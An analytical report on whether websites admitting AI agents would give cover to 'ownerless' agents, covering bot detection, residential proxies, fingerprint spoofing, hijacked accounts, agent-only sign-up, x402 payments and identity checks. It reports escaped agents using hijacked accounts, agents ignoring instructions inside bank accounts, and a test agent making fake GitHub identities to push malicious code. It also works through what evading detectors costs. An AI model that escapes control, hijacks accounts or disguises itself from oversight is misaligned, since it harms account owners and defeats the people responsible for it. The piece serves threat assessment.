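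A bank can refuse only the agents it recognises. PYMNTS reports that Schwab blocks Muse dozens of times a week. According to Rijo, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents by October 21. Either very few of them had asked Muse to log in to Schwab, or Schwab was failing to detect many attempts.

### The agents inside bank accounts

Several banks imposed these restrictions because they worried about what agents might do inside customers' accounts, according to *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported for Axios on October 22 that major American banks were detecting agents they had not authorised in those accounts. Mills's sources, most unnamed, said some agents contacted call centres or seemed to act independently of the customer's instructions.

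In most of these reports, a customer had given an assistant a username and password. The bank hadn't agreed to this, and most banks' guidelines require people to log in themselves. Such an agent isn't ownerless even when it ignores instructions, because its user can change the password and its operator can switch it off.

One bank executive told Mills that the bank struggled to tell agents apart, and to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or whether it had gone rogue and gained access to the account. A bank with this problem might mistake an ownerless agent in an account for a customer's assistant. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", but that is only moderately reassuring if banks can't reliably recognise them.

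In banking, legitimate agent traffic would give cover to an ownerless agent that already had access to an account. Know-your-customer checks still make it hard for such an agent to open its own account, so it would need a hijacked one. The hijacking might be harder to notice if customers share passwords with AI assistants, because a login from an unfamiliar computer in a data centre is then no longer a sure sign of theft.

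### Using another agent's name

An ownerless agent could also hide by spoofing, or giving the name of a well-known agent. Until recently, this did little to help it open an account because sites let friendly bots read but not write.

A browser normally sends a GET request to fetch a page and a POST request to submit something, such as a password or a booking. Search crawlers mainly need GET, so a site could admit anything named Googlebot and refuse its POST requests. This was fairly safe, because an impostor could only fetch pages. An agent that books a hotel has to send POST requests, so a site that wants its business must accept them. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports a warning from the security company Radware that impostors need the same permissions as real agents and can imitate whichever agent has the weakest identity checks. On a site that checks only the agent's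 name, an impostor can now try to log in or buy something.

Bots already commonly impersonate legitimate AI agents. DataDome's *Businesses struggle to identify AI agent traffic*, based on early 2026 data, reports 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta's crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, and 7.9 million that falsely used ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's software uses when it fetches pages for a user. Still, the great majority of requests DataDome saw under each agent's name were apparently genuine. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of requests.

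That average can be badly misleading for a particular page. Cequence found that one online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a popular consumer agent. All of them went to the sign-in page to try stolen passwords, so the agent's name was a good reason for suspicion there. The fake visits were about one and a half times as numerous as the genuine agent visits Cequence counted across five industries that week.

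Pogorelec reports that every one of those visits returned an error, so the disguise didn't get the attackers into any accounts. Their behaviour also revealed them, because a real shopping agent doesn't visit only the sign-in page and fail every time.

DataDome's *AI traffic report* describes a test in which researchers sent requests with false agent names to roughly 700,000 of the most visited websites. Most returned the requested page, and DataDome concluded that for most sites a false name is "effectively a free pass", which overstates the finding. Almost anyone can open a public page, so the researchers would need to compare these requests with ones that gave no name to show that the false names helped. Receiving a page also doesn't show that the site would have accepted a registration.

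The usual reply is that a site can check the name a visitor gives against its network address or signature. Radware recommends address checks, along with extra tests before a visitor changes anything. This reply is convincing against an impostor who only types in a famous name. A site that still trusts names without checking them could fix that problem without turning away any honest agents.

### Honest agents that look like browsers

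Checking an agent's name doesn't help when legitimate agents don't give one. DataDome's *The Great Masquerade* (2025) describes an older understanding that good bots identified themselves and bad bots pretended to be people. To test whether this was still true, the company asked xAI's assistant, Grok, to fetch one page from a test website. The site received 16 requests from 12 network addresses, and none included Grok's name. Some were labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac or Safari on an iPhone, and several of the addresses belonged to home internet providers.

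Muse also looks like a Chrome browser on the network, according to Lagonsin. In Arkose's data, 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions gave no verified identity. Another agent, Instinct, used techniques so common among attackers that 96.8% of its sessions appeared to be medium or high risk. Arkose did not link any session from Instinct or Muse to an attack. If a site blocked everything resembling an attacker, it would lose nearly all of Instinct's users, but making an exception for Instinct could let in attackers who use the same techniques.

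The day after a major consumer platform launched a personal agent in September 2026, a new stream of automated traffic appeared on a large telecoms company's sites. Within three weeks, it grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, passed the second identity check, read bills and put devices in shopping carts, while presenting itself as an ordinary desktop browser. The security firm Cequence spotted it when a browser update came out. Human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but almost all of this traffic switched within about 48 hours, as one would expect if a single operator managed all the browsers.

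The traffic was scored as automated but not malicious, and the telecoms company let it continue under monitoring. This is the clearest example of how legitimate agent traffic could give ownerless agents cover. A few years earlier, a site might well have blocked unidentified software that was logging in to thousands of accounts, but the company now had a harmless explanation for the traffic and risked losing customers if it blocked it.

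An ownerless agent would still have had trouble taking advantage of this. It would have needed customers' passwords, a way to pass their second identity checks, and browsers that behaved like the rest of the fleet. The company was also watching the traffic. But a site that tolerates unidentified automation because most of it is harmless has given up one reason to refuse an ownerless agent, and checking names won't restore it.

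Legitimate agent traffic might give ownerless agents less cover than its volume suggests, because a few companies send most of it. Rijo reports that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests HUMAN counted in October, and that Muse alone sent 59%. A site that can recognise these two companies' agents could serve most customers who use agents and remain strict with unfamiliar programs. HUMAN and DataDome can evidently recognise Muse well enough to count it, even though it looks like Chrome. In DataDome's sample, 99.3% of Muse's requests came from cloud and content delivery networks, which ordinary shoppers rarely use. Smaller sites without such detection tools may have to choose between admitting unidentified programs and refusing them all.

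### How far to trust the figures

DataDome, HUMAN Security, Arkose, Cequence and Radware all sell protection against automated traffic, so they have a reason to make the threat look serious. Nobody outside DataDome has audited its figures. Rijo points out that DataDome's attack counts include attempts it blocked, and that its customers, as sites that pay for protection, may attract more attacks than other sites. About 60% of these customers also have another company's basic bot filter in front of DataDome's, which lowers its counts of automated traffic.

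Companies such as DataDome and Arkose increasingly sell tools that tell good agents from bad ones, and these tools are most valuable when a site can neither block all agents nor admit them all. Arkose's finding that 77.4% of agent sessions were legitimate therefore supports its sales pitch just as well as a finding of widespread fraud would, so it isn't more trustworthy for making the threat look smaller. DataDome's 1.25% figure deserves somewhat more trust on that ground, because it makes AI agents look like a minor part of the web.

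The vendors also measure different things. In early observations in September, HUMAN attributed an average of 72% of daily agent requests to Muse. DataDome attributed 33% of the month's agentic browser requests to Muse, but had detected it only for the last nine days. The rapid growth both companies saw is probably real, but the exact levels are much less certain.

A more basic problem is that a company can count only the impostors it catches. If an ownerless agent convincingly passed as Muse or as a person, it would be counted as such in these statistics. The figures also don't compare how often the same site refused similar hostile agents before and after it began admitting customers' agents, which would be the most direct test of the cover argument.

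The recorded attacks are a poor guide to how an ownerless agent would behave. Password thieves make thousands of attempts and mostly fail, so a site can catch them by their behavior. An ownerless agent selling its work might register once, log in successfully and pay its fees on time, which would make it look much more like a customer's agent. Legitimate agent traffic would therefore hide a quiet ownerless agent better than it hides the criminals in the data. But a quiet agent is also the kind most likely to pass as human on a site that refuses all automation, and if it can already do that, it gains little from the cover.

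## How easily does automation already pass as human?

The cover argument depends on ownerless agents benefiting when websites stop blocking automation. The usual reply is that blocking automation never kept out anyone determined. Programs have posed as people for years using tools that anyone can rent, and a program that passes as human can register on a site meant only for people. If an ownerless agent can use the same tools, it doesn't need the site to allow agents.

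However, an ownerless agent that sells its work needs an account that stays open. It has to pass as human on the particular sites where it needs accounts, and keep doing so at a price it can afford. Researchers have often measured how many disguised programs get in, but there is much less evidence on how long they stay in or what that costs.

### What each disguise hides

A visitor's network address can be an early sign of automation, because people mostly browse from home or on a phone, while many programs run in data centres. A *residential proxy* hides the data centre by relaying a customer's traffic through a device on somebody's home broadband, so the request arrives with an address from a consumer internet provider (Rijo, *Explaining residential proxy*, 2026).

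Households often don't know that proxy services are using their internet connections. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026) describes apps that offer a small reward for sharing unused bandwidth, which can send strangers' traffic through the user's connection. *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) lists other sources of these connections, including streaming boxes, smart TV apps, browser extensions and pirated games. The Digital Citizens Alliance, an internet safety group, estimates that proxy services have used 20 million US connections (Muncaster, 2026, *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services*).

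CrowdSec's *Inside a Residential Proxy Botnet* (2026) describes an operation that copied web pages in bulk from 51,000 home IP addresses. The addresses belonged to real broadband customers, so a site that blocked them would also block those customers. Blocking by address or by country didn't work because the addresses were scattered across many networks and changed quickly. CrowdSec, which sells bot detection, instead recognised the operation by the technical traits of its software.

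Timing can also reveal the relay. The home device itself sets up the basic connection to the website, but the encrypted exchange that follows often has to travel to the customer's computer and back, which takes longer. *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026) reports that the difference is often large enough to identify residential proxy traffic.

Some commercial AI agents use proxies, so detecting a proxy doesn't establish whether a visitor is hostile. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six agents visit test websites. The cloud versions of two agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, connected through residential proxies in the United States, and each appeared to come from more than 30 different networks.

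Sites can examine a visitor's device as well as its address. A script in the page can read traits such as the screen size, installed fonts and number of processor cores, which together make up a *browser fingerprint*. An *anti-detect browser* presents the traits of a different, ordinary device, so one computer can run many accounts that seem to belong to unconnected people. But the false traits have to agree with each other and with what the same device reported last time. A site has good reason to suspect a visitor who claims to be using a phone but whose device has the fonts of a desktop computer.

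Altering these traits can make a program easier to spot. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that Skyvern reported a false screen size and time zone, among other changes, and had fingerprints that matched no other agent or person in the study. Fayolle and colleagues found that the stealth modes of two agents often made the agents easier to detect.

A *hijacked account* lets a new visitor pass as an established user. The real owner has already registered and passed any know-your-customer checks, and may have confirmed a phone number, added a payment card and used the account normally for years. Akamai's *Fraud and Abuse Report 2025* describes bots that try stolen usernames and passwords on financial services. Even when a password works, the site can detect an unfamiliar device or a sudden change in activity, and the owner can notice a message they didn't send.

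### How many websites check at all?

A program has to pass as human only on sites that check for bots, and most of the popular websites DataDome tested in June 2026 let even crude bots through. DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 sites, and on 65.3% of them all ten got through without a block or a challenge. Only 2.4% of the sites stopped all ten. DataDome's *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) adds that 5.5% of sites stopped every basic bot, and 3.1% stopped every bot that used a real browser.

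DataDome also reports that full protection, meaning that a site stopped every type of bot in the test, has become rarer. In 2024, 8.4% of the tested sites had it, but only 2.8% did a year later and 2.4% in the 2026 test. The last decline may come from changes to the test, which in 2026 added more advanced bots and more bots that falsely claimed to be AI agents. Rijo notes that the sample had also grown from 16,948 sites the year before.

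A more serious limitation is that DataDome tried only homepages. A shop has little reason to turn bots away from its homepage but may guard its sign-up form much more closely. The test is therefore good evidence that an ownerless agent could read much of the popular web without any disguise, but weak evidence that it could open an account.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) also found that most popular sites let automated browsers in. The study used four browser set-ups to visit 10,000 top sites. Sites blocked 15% of visits from a version of Chromium that ran without a visible window, and 7% of visits from the others. But 46% of the sites checked for traits that only automated browsers have, so many must have checked and still served the page. These sites could act more strictly on the same information at a sign-up form, so a program that can load the homepage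 might fail there.

Blocking also depended on which company delivered the site. Sites behind Cloudflare blocked 37% of visits and those behind Akamai blocked 26%, compared with 0% to 16% for providers that don't turn on bot detection by default. An ownerless agent that can choose where to do business could therefore avoid the stricter sites, unless its customers are there.

Paying for protection doesn't guarantee that it works. DataDome (2025) reported that other popular vendors' tools detected between 6% and 42% of its test bots. DataDome competes with these vendors and left itself out of the comparison, so the exact range deserves some scepticism. In the bad bot traffic DataDome sampled on its customers' sites in the year to June 2026, 49% came from simple bots that made no effort to hide. Presumably their operators find enough unprotected sites that they don't bother to disguise the bots.

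### Bots for hire in 2023

Some of the best evidence on how disguised bots fare against sites that check for them is now three years old. For *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues bought traffic from 20 services that promised realistic visitors. They gave each service a different secret web address on their own test site, so they knew that every request to those addresses came from a bot. The services sent 507,080 requests between September and November 2023, and two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, checked each one.

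DataDome missed 44.56% of the requests and BotD missed 52.93%. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) The averages are a poor guide to any one service, as this selection from the 20 shows.

| Bot service | Requests | Missed by DataDome | Missed by BotD |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 121,500 | 44.0% | 71.6% |
| S3 | 54,746 | 74.9% | 10.3% |
| S7 | 28,940 | 2.6% | 40.0% |
| S14 | 4,920 | 83.7% | 90.1% |
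| S15 | 4,219 | 11.1% | 100% |
| S16 | 4,174 | 4.5% | 0.02% |

Bot traffic that got past one detector often failed to get past the other. BotD missed every request from the service labelled S15, while DataDome caught almost 90% of them. Another service, S16, promised the same kind of realistic traffic as the rest, but its requests rarely got past either detector. A buyer who didn't know which detector a site used could not have predicted whether the traffic would get through.

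The bots that got through took few precautions. About 83% of all requests came from networks already linked to bots on public lists, and roughly half of those still got through. Many bots also had internally inconsistent fingerprints. When the researchers wrote rules to catch these inconsistencies, the traffic that DataDome missed fell by 48.11% and the traffic that BotD missed fell by 44.95%. With these rules, DataDome would have missed about 23% of requests and BotD about 29%. The rules also wrongly flagged about 3% of real users.

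These bots only had to load a page, because website owners buy such traffic to inflate their visitor numbers and collect more advertising money. A program that opens an account has to fill in a form and often confirm an email address or phone number, which gives a detector more to examine. The study shows that paid disguises could beat commercial detectors in 2023, but bots and detectors have both changed since then, so its rates are not estimates for today.

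### Can a website tell an undeclared AI agent from a person?

An ownerless agent could do things that most bots of 2023 could not, such as work out an unfamiliar form or solve a puzzle meant for people. Fayolle and colleagues protected test sites with nine combinations of defences, including puzzles, hidden checks that score each visitor, and calculations that the visitor's browser must complete. In January and February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome both got past all nine using the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models have become much more capable since then, so puzzles alone are unlikely to stop a current agent.

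An agent can get past a site's defences and still not look human. The researchers could tell every agent apart from a person, and from the other agents, using records of the same visits. But their comparison with people was narrow, because all the human visits came from the researchers' own two computers.

Wang and colleagues had seven agents and 56 students each book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. They then trained a classifier to identify each visitor as a person or a particular agent. They scored it with F1, which accounts for both misses and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. The classifier scored 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone.

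The students typed slowly and unevenly and moved the mouse in continuous paths. The agents pasted text, filled fields directly or typed with only milliseconds between keys, and their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac while using another operating system's paste shortcut.

The classifier was trained on the same seven agents and three tasks it was tested on, which made classification easier. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a task left out of training, the behaviour score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. Adding fingerprints raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. The combined method needed about a minute of observation to reach its best accuracy, so a site could use it before a visitor finished registering.

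Real sites may be much worse at detecting agents. When the researchers turned on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed every task. The controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. Paid tools may catch more, but a small site that relied on the free ones would have let in agents that the researchers' own method easily recognised.

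In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (July 2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of behaviour a site would have to record to detect an agent. They trained thousands of classifiers on different combinations of 17 measures. Two measures were enough to catch every agent session: how often the mouse moved, and how many clicks followed a sudden jump of the pointer. The researchers also disguised the agent's mouse movements in several ways, and the classifier still caught every session.

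That result comes from a narrow set of data. All 1,025 ordinary agent sessions came from one model, Claude, controlling Chrome through one automation tool, Playwright. The researchers simulated the bots, and their human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep bots out. The agent typed and scrolled, but these people didn't. Detection still worked after the researchers removed the measures most affected by this difference, which makes it less likely that the classifier had only learned to tell the tasks apart.

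They traced the signal to the way Playwright produces clicks and scrolling, and found no sign that it came from the model's reasoning. A very capable model therefore isn't necessarily harder to detect than a weak one. The method is useful for now because many agents rely on Playwright or something similar, but an agent that controls the browser differently might not show the same signs.

Detectors that sites trained before AI agents became common could also mistake agents for people. When Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors only on people and ordinary bots, three of them each misclassified between 30% and 39.1% of agent sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent session, but it relied on incidental signs such as missing scroll data.

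A classifier that is accurate in a test can still raise many false alarms on a site where agents are rare. When the two-measure classifier labelled a session as an agent, it was right 99.4% of the time, but the test contained equal numbers of people, bots and agents. This implies that it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of the people and bots. Suppose a site receives 100,000 visits and undeclared agents make 100 of them. At the same error rates, the classifier would flag all 100 agents and about 300 other visitors, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The site could reasonably ask flagged visitors to pass a further check, but if it refused them all, it would turn away mostly people and ordinary bots.

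In *Proof-of-Agentness*, an October study, Xu and Li (2026) looked for a way for services built for agents to keep out simpler scripts. They recorded 720 visits to a test shop: 72 by 12 people, 216 by AI agents and 432 by simpler bots. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on 600 test visits. They sometimes confused simpler bots with AI agents, but never mistook a program for a person or the reverse.

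Only 24 of those test visits were human, and they came from four people. Even if the visits had been independent, a classifier that wrongly flags 12% of human visits would get through 24 without an error about one time in 20. Xu and Li acknowledge that the dataset is small and call for a larger study.

Most of the agents in these studies behaved as their makers had designed them to, and Wang and colleagues note that current agents don't actively evade detection by default. But in a November stress test, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (*Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, 2026) found that an agent designed to evade detection could get past many current defences. The studies suggest that a site can recognise most ordinary agents today with careful checks, but they give little assurance that it can recognise one built to hide.

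### Why behaviour can't reveal an owner

Even a perfect detector would not show who owns an agent. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used request timing, network connection details and behaviour on the page to distinguish six agent systems from each other, from people and from traditional crawlers. Their method was 100% accurate on their own test site, but it identifies the product, not the person or company using it.

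Suppose a traveller, a criminal and an ownerless agent all use the same version of Browser Use. Their mouse movements and typing could look identical because they would come from the same code. The traveller can stop their agent, the criminal can in principle be found, and nobody is responsible for the ownerless agent, but these differences don't affect how the software clicks a button. A site might notice suspicious behaviour, such as trying hundreds of passwords, but that wouldn't show whether an agent has an owner, since either kind may behave well or badly.

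This didn't matter much on a site that refused all automation. But if the site now admits agents without confirming who operates them, the same detector can show only that an ownerless agent is automated, which is no longer a reason to block it.

Good detection therefore weakens the reply to the cover argument. The more reliably a site could recognise and refuse AI agents, the more an ownerless agent gains when the site stops refusing them. The reply is strongest for sites that never checked and for agents that could have evaded the checks. The detection studies suggest that an ordinary agent could benefit considerably from being openly allowed into a well-defended site.

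### What it costs to keep up a disguise

An agent that rents a service to pass as human has to keep paying for as long as it uses the service. DataDome blames the decline in website protection partly on "low-cost" bot services, but the price of a single attempt is only part of the total cost.

 Attempts fail, and sites close accounts that they later recognise as false. If an agent pays *d* a day to rent the disguise and *c* for each attempt to open an account, a fraction *q* of attempts succeed, and each account lasts *L* days, then keeping one account open costs on average

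*d* + *c* / (*q* × *L*)

per day. As an invented example, say the rental is $0.50 a day, an attempt costs $1, half of all attempts succeed and an account lasts 20 days. The agent then pays $0.60 a day. If the site improves its checks so that one attempt in ten succeeds and an account lasts four days, the agent pays $3 a day, although nobody has raised a price. An agent that needs ten accounts would see its bill rise from $6 to $30 a day. That could ruin an agent with a thin margin, but one that earns well from a single account would hardly notice.

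Among the bot services of 2023, DataDome missed 2.56% of requests from the least successful and 97.12% from the most successful. If both had charged the same per request, getting one request through would have cost about 38 times as much with the least successful service as with the most successful.

A disguise is also more likely to be detected the longer it is used. If a site has a 1% chance of detecting a false account each day, about 37% of such accounts remain undetected after 100 days. In practice, detection is probably less steady, and a site may miss a disguise for months, then update its detector and close every account that relies on it. The rules that Venugopalan and colleagues wrote would have had a similar effect, since they caught nearly half of the previously missed traffic at once. If copies of an ownerless agent all used the same software, one new rule could expose them together.

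An agent that relies on a residential proxy network to pass as human can lose its disguise without making any mistake if the network is disrupted. In January 2026, Google disrupted IPIDEA, one of the largest such networks. More than 550 threat groups had used its addresses in a single week that month, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. The disruption cut the network's available devices by millions, TechRadar reports. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) credits research by the companies Spur and Lumen with informing the operation.

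Customers who lost access to IPIDEA could look for another supplier, and the botnet that CrowdSec described in December had plenty of home IP addresses. The takedown probably made disguise less reliable for a while, but still available. A criminal can wait out such an interruption, but an ownerless agent has to keep paying for its servers and its model while it can't reach its accounts, so a long enough interruption could use up its savings.

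The supply of stolen passwords is also unreliable. DataDome saw credential stuffing surge, fall by nearly 90% and later climb to new daily highs. It suggests that attackers pause to collect new passwords or change their infrastructure. Most attempts also fail, including all of those that Cequence recorded at one marketplace.

An agent using a hijacked account risks losing it to the real owner, and no proxy or browser can remove that risk. The owner may see an unfamiliar purchase, get an alert about a new device or find that the password no longer works. They can then prove their identity to the company and take the account back. An ownerless agent can't easily win that dispute because it has no identity document and nobody to speak for it on the phone.

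How soon an owner notices that an agent has hijacked their account depends on what the agent does with it. An agent that sells its work through the account has to redirect the payments and answer customers in the owner's name, and both leave signs. If it only stores files in an account the owner has forgotten, it might stay for years. OpenAI's escaped agents used one hijacked account for storage and another as a relay, and an owner could easily miss either use. But Hugging Face replaced two of the credentials those agents had taken as part of its ordinary clean-up, before it knew whose agents they were.

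Passing as human is therefore much easier for a program that only reads pages than for one that needs to keep an account. A program that copies public pages can lose an IP address every few minutes and continue from another. An agent trying to build a business loses its reviews, customers and any unpaid earnings each time a site closes its account, and has to start again. Existing disguises are thus a good substitute for an agent-friendly web when an agent only needs to read, but a much less dependable one when it needs an account to last.

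## Which barriers would an agent-friendly web lower, and by how much?

A more agent-friendly web helps an agent only at the steps where sites used to catch it, so the effect varies by barrier.

Sites can become friendlier to agents in two ways. A shop may stop refusing programs that it recognises, but an ownerless agent still has to pass as one of the customers' agents the shop wants. Or a company may remove a step that required a person, for example by letting software open its own account. An ownerless agent can then use the service openly, without having to hide among other agents.

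### Reading pages

If more websites tolerated agents, finding information online would become very little easier for them. Most of the popular homepages that DataDome tested already let in even crude bots, and a program that one site turns away can often find the same facts on another.

Pages that cost money are a partial exception. A subscription usually requires an account and a card, but x402, a payment standard for software, lets a publisher charge for one article, video or dataset at a time. An ownerless agent with some cryptocurrency could therefore buy pages it couldn't subscribe to. The gain is probably small, since most of the pages it needs are free.

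### Opening an account

If a site that checks for automation at sign-up starts to allow it, the site has one less reason to refuse an agent. It can still require an email address, a phone number or a payment card. How much an agent gains depends on whether it used to fail because it was automated or because it lacked one of these.

An accident in July 2026 showed that a capable agent can open accounts on a large site without any such tolerance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, one agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created several fake identities on GitHub, where programmers publish and review code. It used them to press a project's maintainer to accept malicious code. Later agents found and used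 accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and GitHub helped the institute remove what the agents had left.

GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, so they signed up without the help of a friendly policy. This suggests that the strongest models would gain little at sign-up if GitHub became more tolerant. But a handful of accounts on one site is too small a sample to establish a success rate. Weaker models may fail far more often, and so may any model on a stricter site.

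The attack failed because a person judged the code on its merits. A site that admits agents can keep this kind of review, because it works the same way whether a person or a program submits the code.

### Accounts that software can open by itself

Some companies have removed the person from sign-up. Cloudflare's *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* (2026) announced on June 19 that agents could publish small programs on its network without anyone signing up first. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, describes the usual process as "a wall built for humans". The motive is partly competitive, since an agent working in the background has nobody to click through a login page, so it gets stuck and may switch to another host.

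The agent uses Cloudflare's ordinary publishing tool. If the tool finds no login, it prints a hint, and the agent repeats the command with one extra option. Continuing counts as accepting Cloudflare's terms. The tool then completes a *proof of work*, a calculation whose only purpose is to use up computing time. In the example from Cloudflare's *Claim deployments (temporary accounts)*, the tool repeats one step 16 million times in a row, which probably takes an ordinary computer less than a minute.

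Older sign-up pages used picture puzzles that were easy for people and hard for programs. A program can easily complete a proof of work, which nobody could do by hand. Requiring one makes it more expensive to create thousands of accounts but gives no information about who wants them. Cloudflare also limits how quickly visitors can create these accounts and may reject requests that fail further abuse checks.

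Cloudflare deletes a temporary account and everything in it after 60 minutes unless somebody signs in and claims it. In that hour the agent can publish up to 1,000 files of at most 5 MiB each and use a database of up to 100 MB. That is enough for a small website or a simple program, but the supported features don't include running a language model. The agent can open another account when the first expires, but its site would probably have a new address, because the address includes a name tied to the account. Any links that customers had saved would then stop working every hour.

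The gain for an ownerless agent is therefore small. The agent could use the account to test a program or host a page for a single transaction, but it would struggle to run a shop. The developer Simon Willison tried the feature two days after its launch and found that it worked as advertised. His post, also titled *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Willison, 2026), adds that the AI label isn't really necessary because the feature is useful to everyone. An ownerless agent could have used it just as well if Cloudflare had not marketed it for AI agents.

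Cloudflare still wants a known customer for a lasting account. Cloudflare (2026) describes a process, built with the payment company Stripe, that lets an agent open an account, buy a domain name and start a paid subscription. The agent acts for a user who has signed in to Stripe, and Stripe vouches for that user's identity. A person must accept Cloudflare's terms. Stripe caps spending at $100 a month with each provider unless the user raises the limit.

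Such services still bill an identified customer, though their marketing can give the wrong impression. Stripe quotes an executive at the hosting company Fly.io who says an agent can now set up everything "without needing a human in the loop to get credentials". No person has to do the setup, but an ownerless agent would still have to hijack a customer's account or deceive the customer.

This route may become a weaker check on ownerless agents as more platforms adopt it. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to take Stripe's role, and would then depend on what that platform knows about its users. A payment company has to know its customers fairly well, but a coding tool may require only an email address. If many platforms with such light checks joined, an ownerless agent could find it much easier to get a lasting account, even with Cloudflare's own rules unchanged.

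### Email addresses and phone numbers

Most sites send a code or a link to a new customer's email address. AgentMail sells mailboxes that AI agents can create with no person involved, but it restricts what the agents can send (AgentMail, *Agent Onboarding*).

| What the agent has provided | What its mailbox can do |
|---|---|
| No person's address | Receive email, but send none |
| A person's address, not yet confirmed | Send 10 emails a day, only to that person |
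| A person's address, confirmed with a six-digit code | Send 100 emails a day, to at most 10 different recipients in the first week |

An agent only needs to receive mail to confirm an address at another site. To send mail, it needs a human contact, but the six-digit code shows only that somebody can read mail at the contact's address. AgentMail assumes that the reader is a person. So even a company built for agents relies on the human-only assumption, but applies it to the owner's mailbox.

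Nylas (2026), a competitor, launched its own agent mailboxes in April with guides to signing up for other companies' services and reading one-time codes from the agent's inbox. One example is a purchasing agent that needs a buyer's profile on a marketplace. In the guide, the agent receives the confirmation email and finishes the registration on its own.

Mailbox services for agents save them some trouble, but a confirmed email address was never strong evidence that a user is a person. Free and disposable mailboxes have existed for decades, and spammers have used them in bulk. An agent mailbox can even make access harder, because a site that refuses automation could block every address at a domain it knows to be for agents, while a program with an ordinary webmail address would get through.

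A phone number is a stronger check because numbers cost money and are in limited supply. The Nylas guide covers codes sent by email, not by text message. A site that allows agents can still ask for a number, and an agent without one then has to rent one, borrow one or go elsewhere, as it would on a web that blocks agents. This barrier would fall only if sites stopped asking for numbers. Some may stop because a customer's assistant has no phone of its own, but they could just as well send the code to the customer.

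### Paying

Payment has changed more than sign-up. An x402 purchase takes four steps, according to Base's explanation for people who build agents. Base is a blockchain network developed by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase.

1. The agent asks a server for something, such as a page of data.
2. The server replies with the web's standard code for "Payment Required", 402, along with the price, the digital currency it accepts and the network to use.
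3. The agent's wallet signs a payment and sends the request again.
4. The server checks the payment through an intermediary, collects the money on the blockchain and sends the data.

The exchange takes seconds, and payment is usually in a *stablecoin*, a cryptocurrency that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value such as one dollar. Any agent with money in its wallet can buy from any seller that accepts x402, without an account with the seller or anyone's approval. The designers of x402 contrast this with a process in which a customer creates an account, adds a payment method that requires an identity check, buys credit and looks after a secret key. Cloudflare's *Agentic Payments*, a guide last updated in August 2026, makes the same comparison.

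Ownerless agents could already hold cryptocurrency, but they could spend it only with sellers that accepted it, and many of those sellers still required an account. With x402, an agent doesn't have to open an account, prove an identity or stay in good standing with the seller. A site can close an account if it notices odd activity, but it has less to act on when purchases aren't linked by an account. It can still refuse a particular wallet.

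An ownerless agent still has to get money before it can spend it through x402. If it earns dollars through a marketplace that pays into bank accounts, it must first find a way to convert them into cryptocurrency, and the larger exchanges check identities much as banks do. It might instead charge other programs through x402, keeping both its income and its spending outside the banks. That could matter a great deal if other agents want to buy its work. But the companies behind the main dollar stablecoins can freeze coins held in a particular wallet, so the agent wouldn't fully control this money. Other payment systems for agents would help it much less because they carry a cardholder's identity.

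### Passing a know-your-customer check

Even if a bank let AI assistants submit applications, it would still have to identify a real person or company as its customer. Accepting agents would therefore do almost nothing directly to lower this barrier.

Older evidence suggested that models couldn't get past identity checks by themselves either. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, consists of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. In one of them, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card that would fool a simple know-your-customer system. All seven leading models the institute tested failed completely. Some drew the card from scratch with basic graphics code.

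That result is weak evidence about today's models, because better image generators came out soon after the tests and the institute expected scores to improve substantially. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey published in June 2026, still names identity verification as a particular weakness, but it seems to be citing the 2025 tests. Real banks may also ask for live video and compare the document with official records, so a convincing picture might not be enough.

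The agent-friendly web could weaken this barrier indirectly by making it easier for agents to hire people. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform on which agents pay people to do tasks in the physical world. An ownerless agent could look there for someone to pass a check on its behalf. It could already try ordinary job sites, but it would usually have to pose as a person. The account would be in the name of whoever passed the check, so investigators would have somebody to question and most people would have a good reason to refuse.

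### Renting computing power

RepliBench also tested whether models could sign up for Amazon's cloud service, with simulated email and text-message checks. In 2025, models were already good at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing servers of a sensible size and handling cryptocurrency transactions. Using the site was therefore not the main obstacle, so a cloud company that merely tolerated automation would help agents less than one that changed how customers pay or prove who they are.

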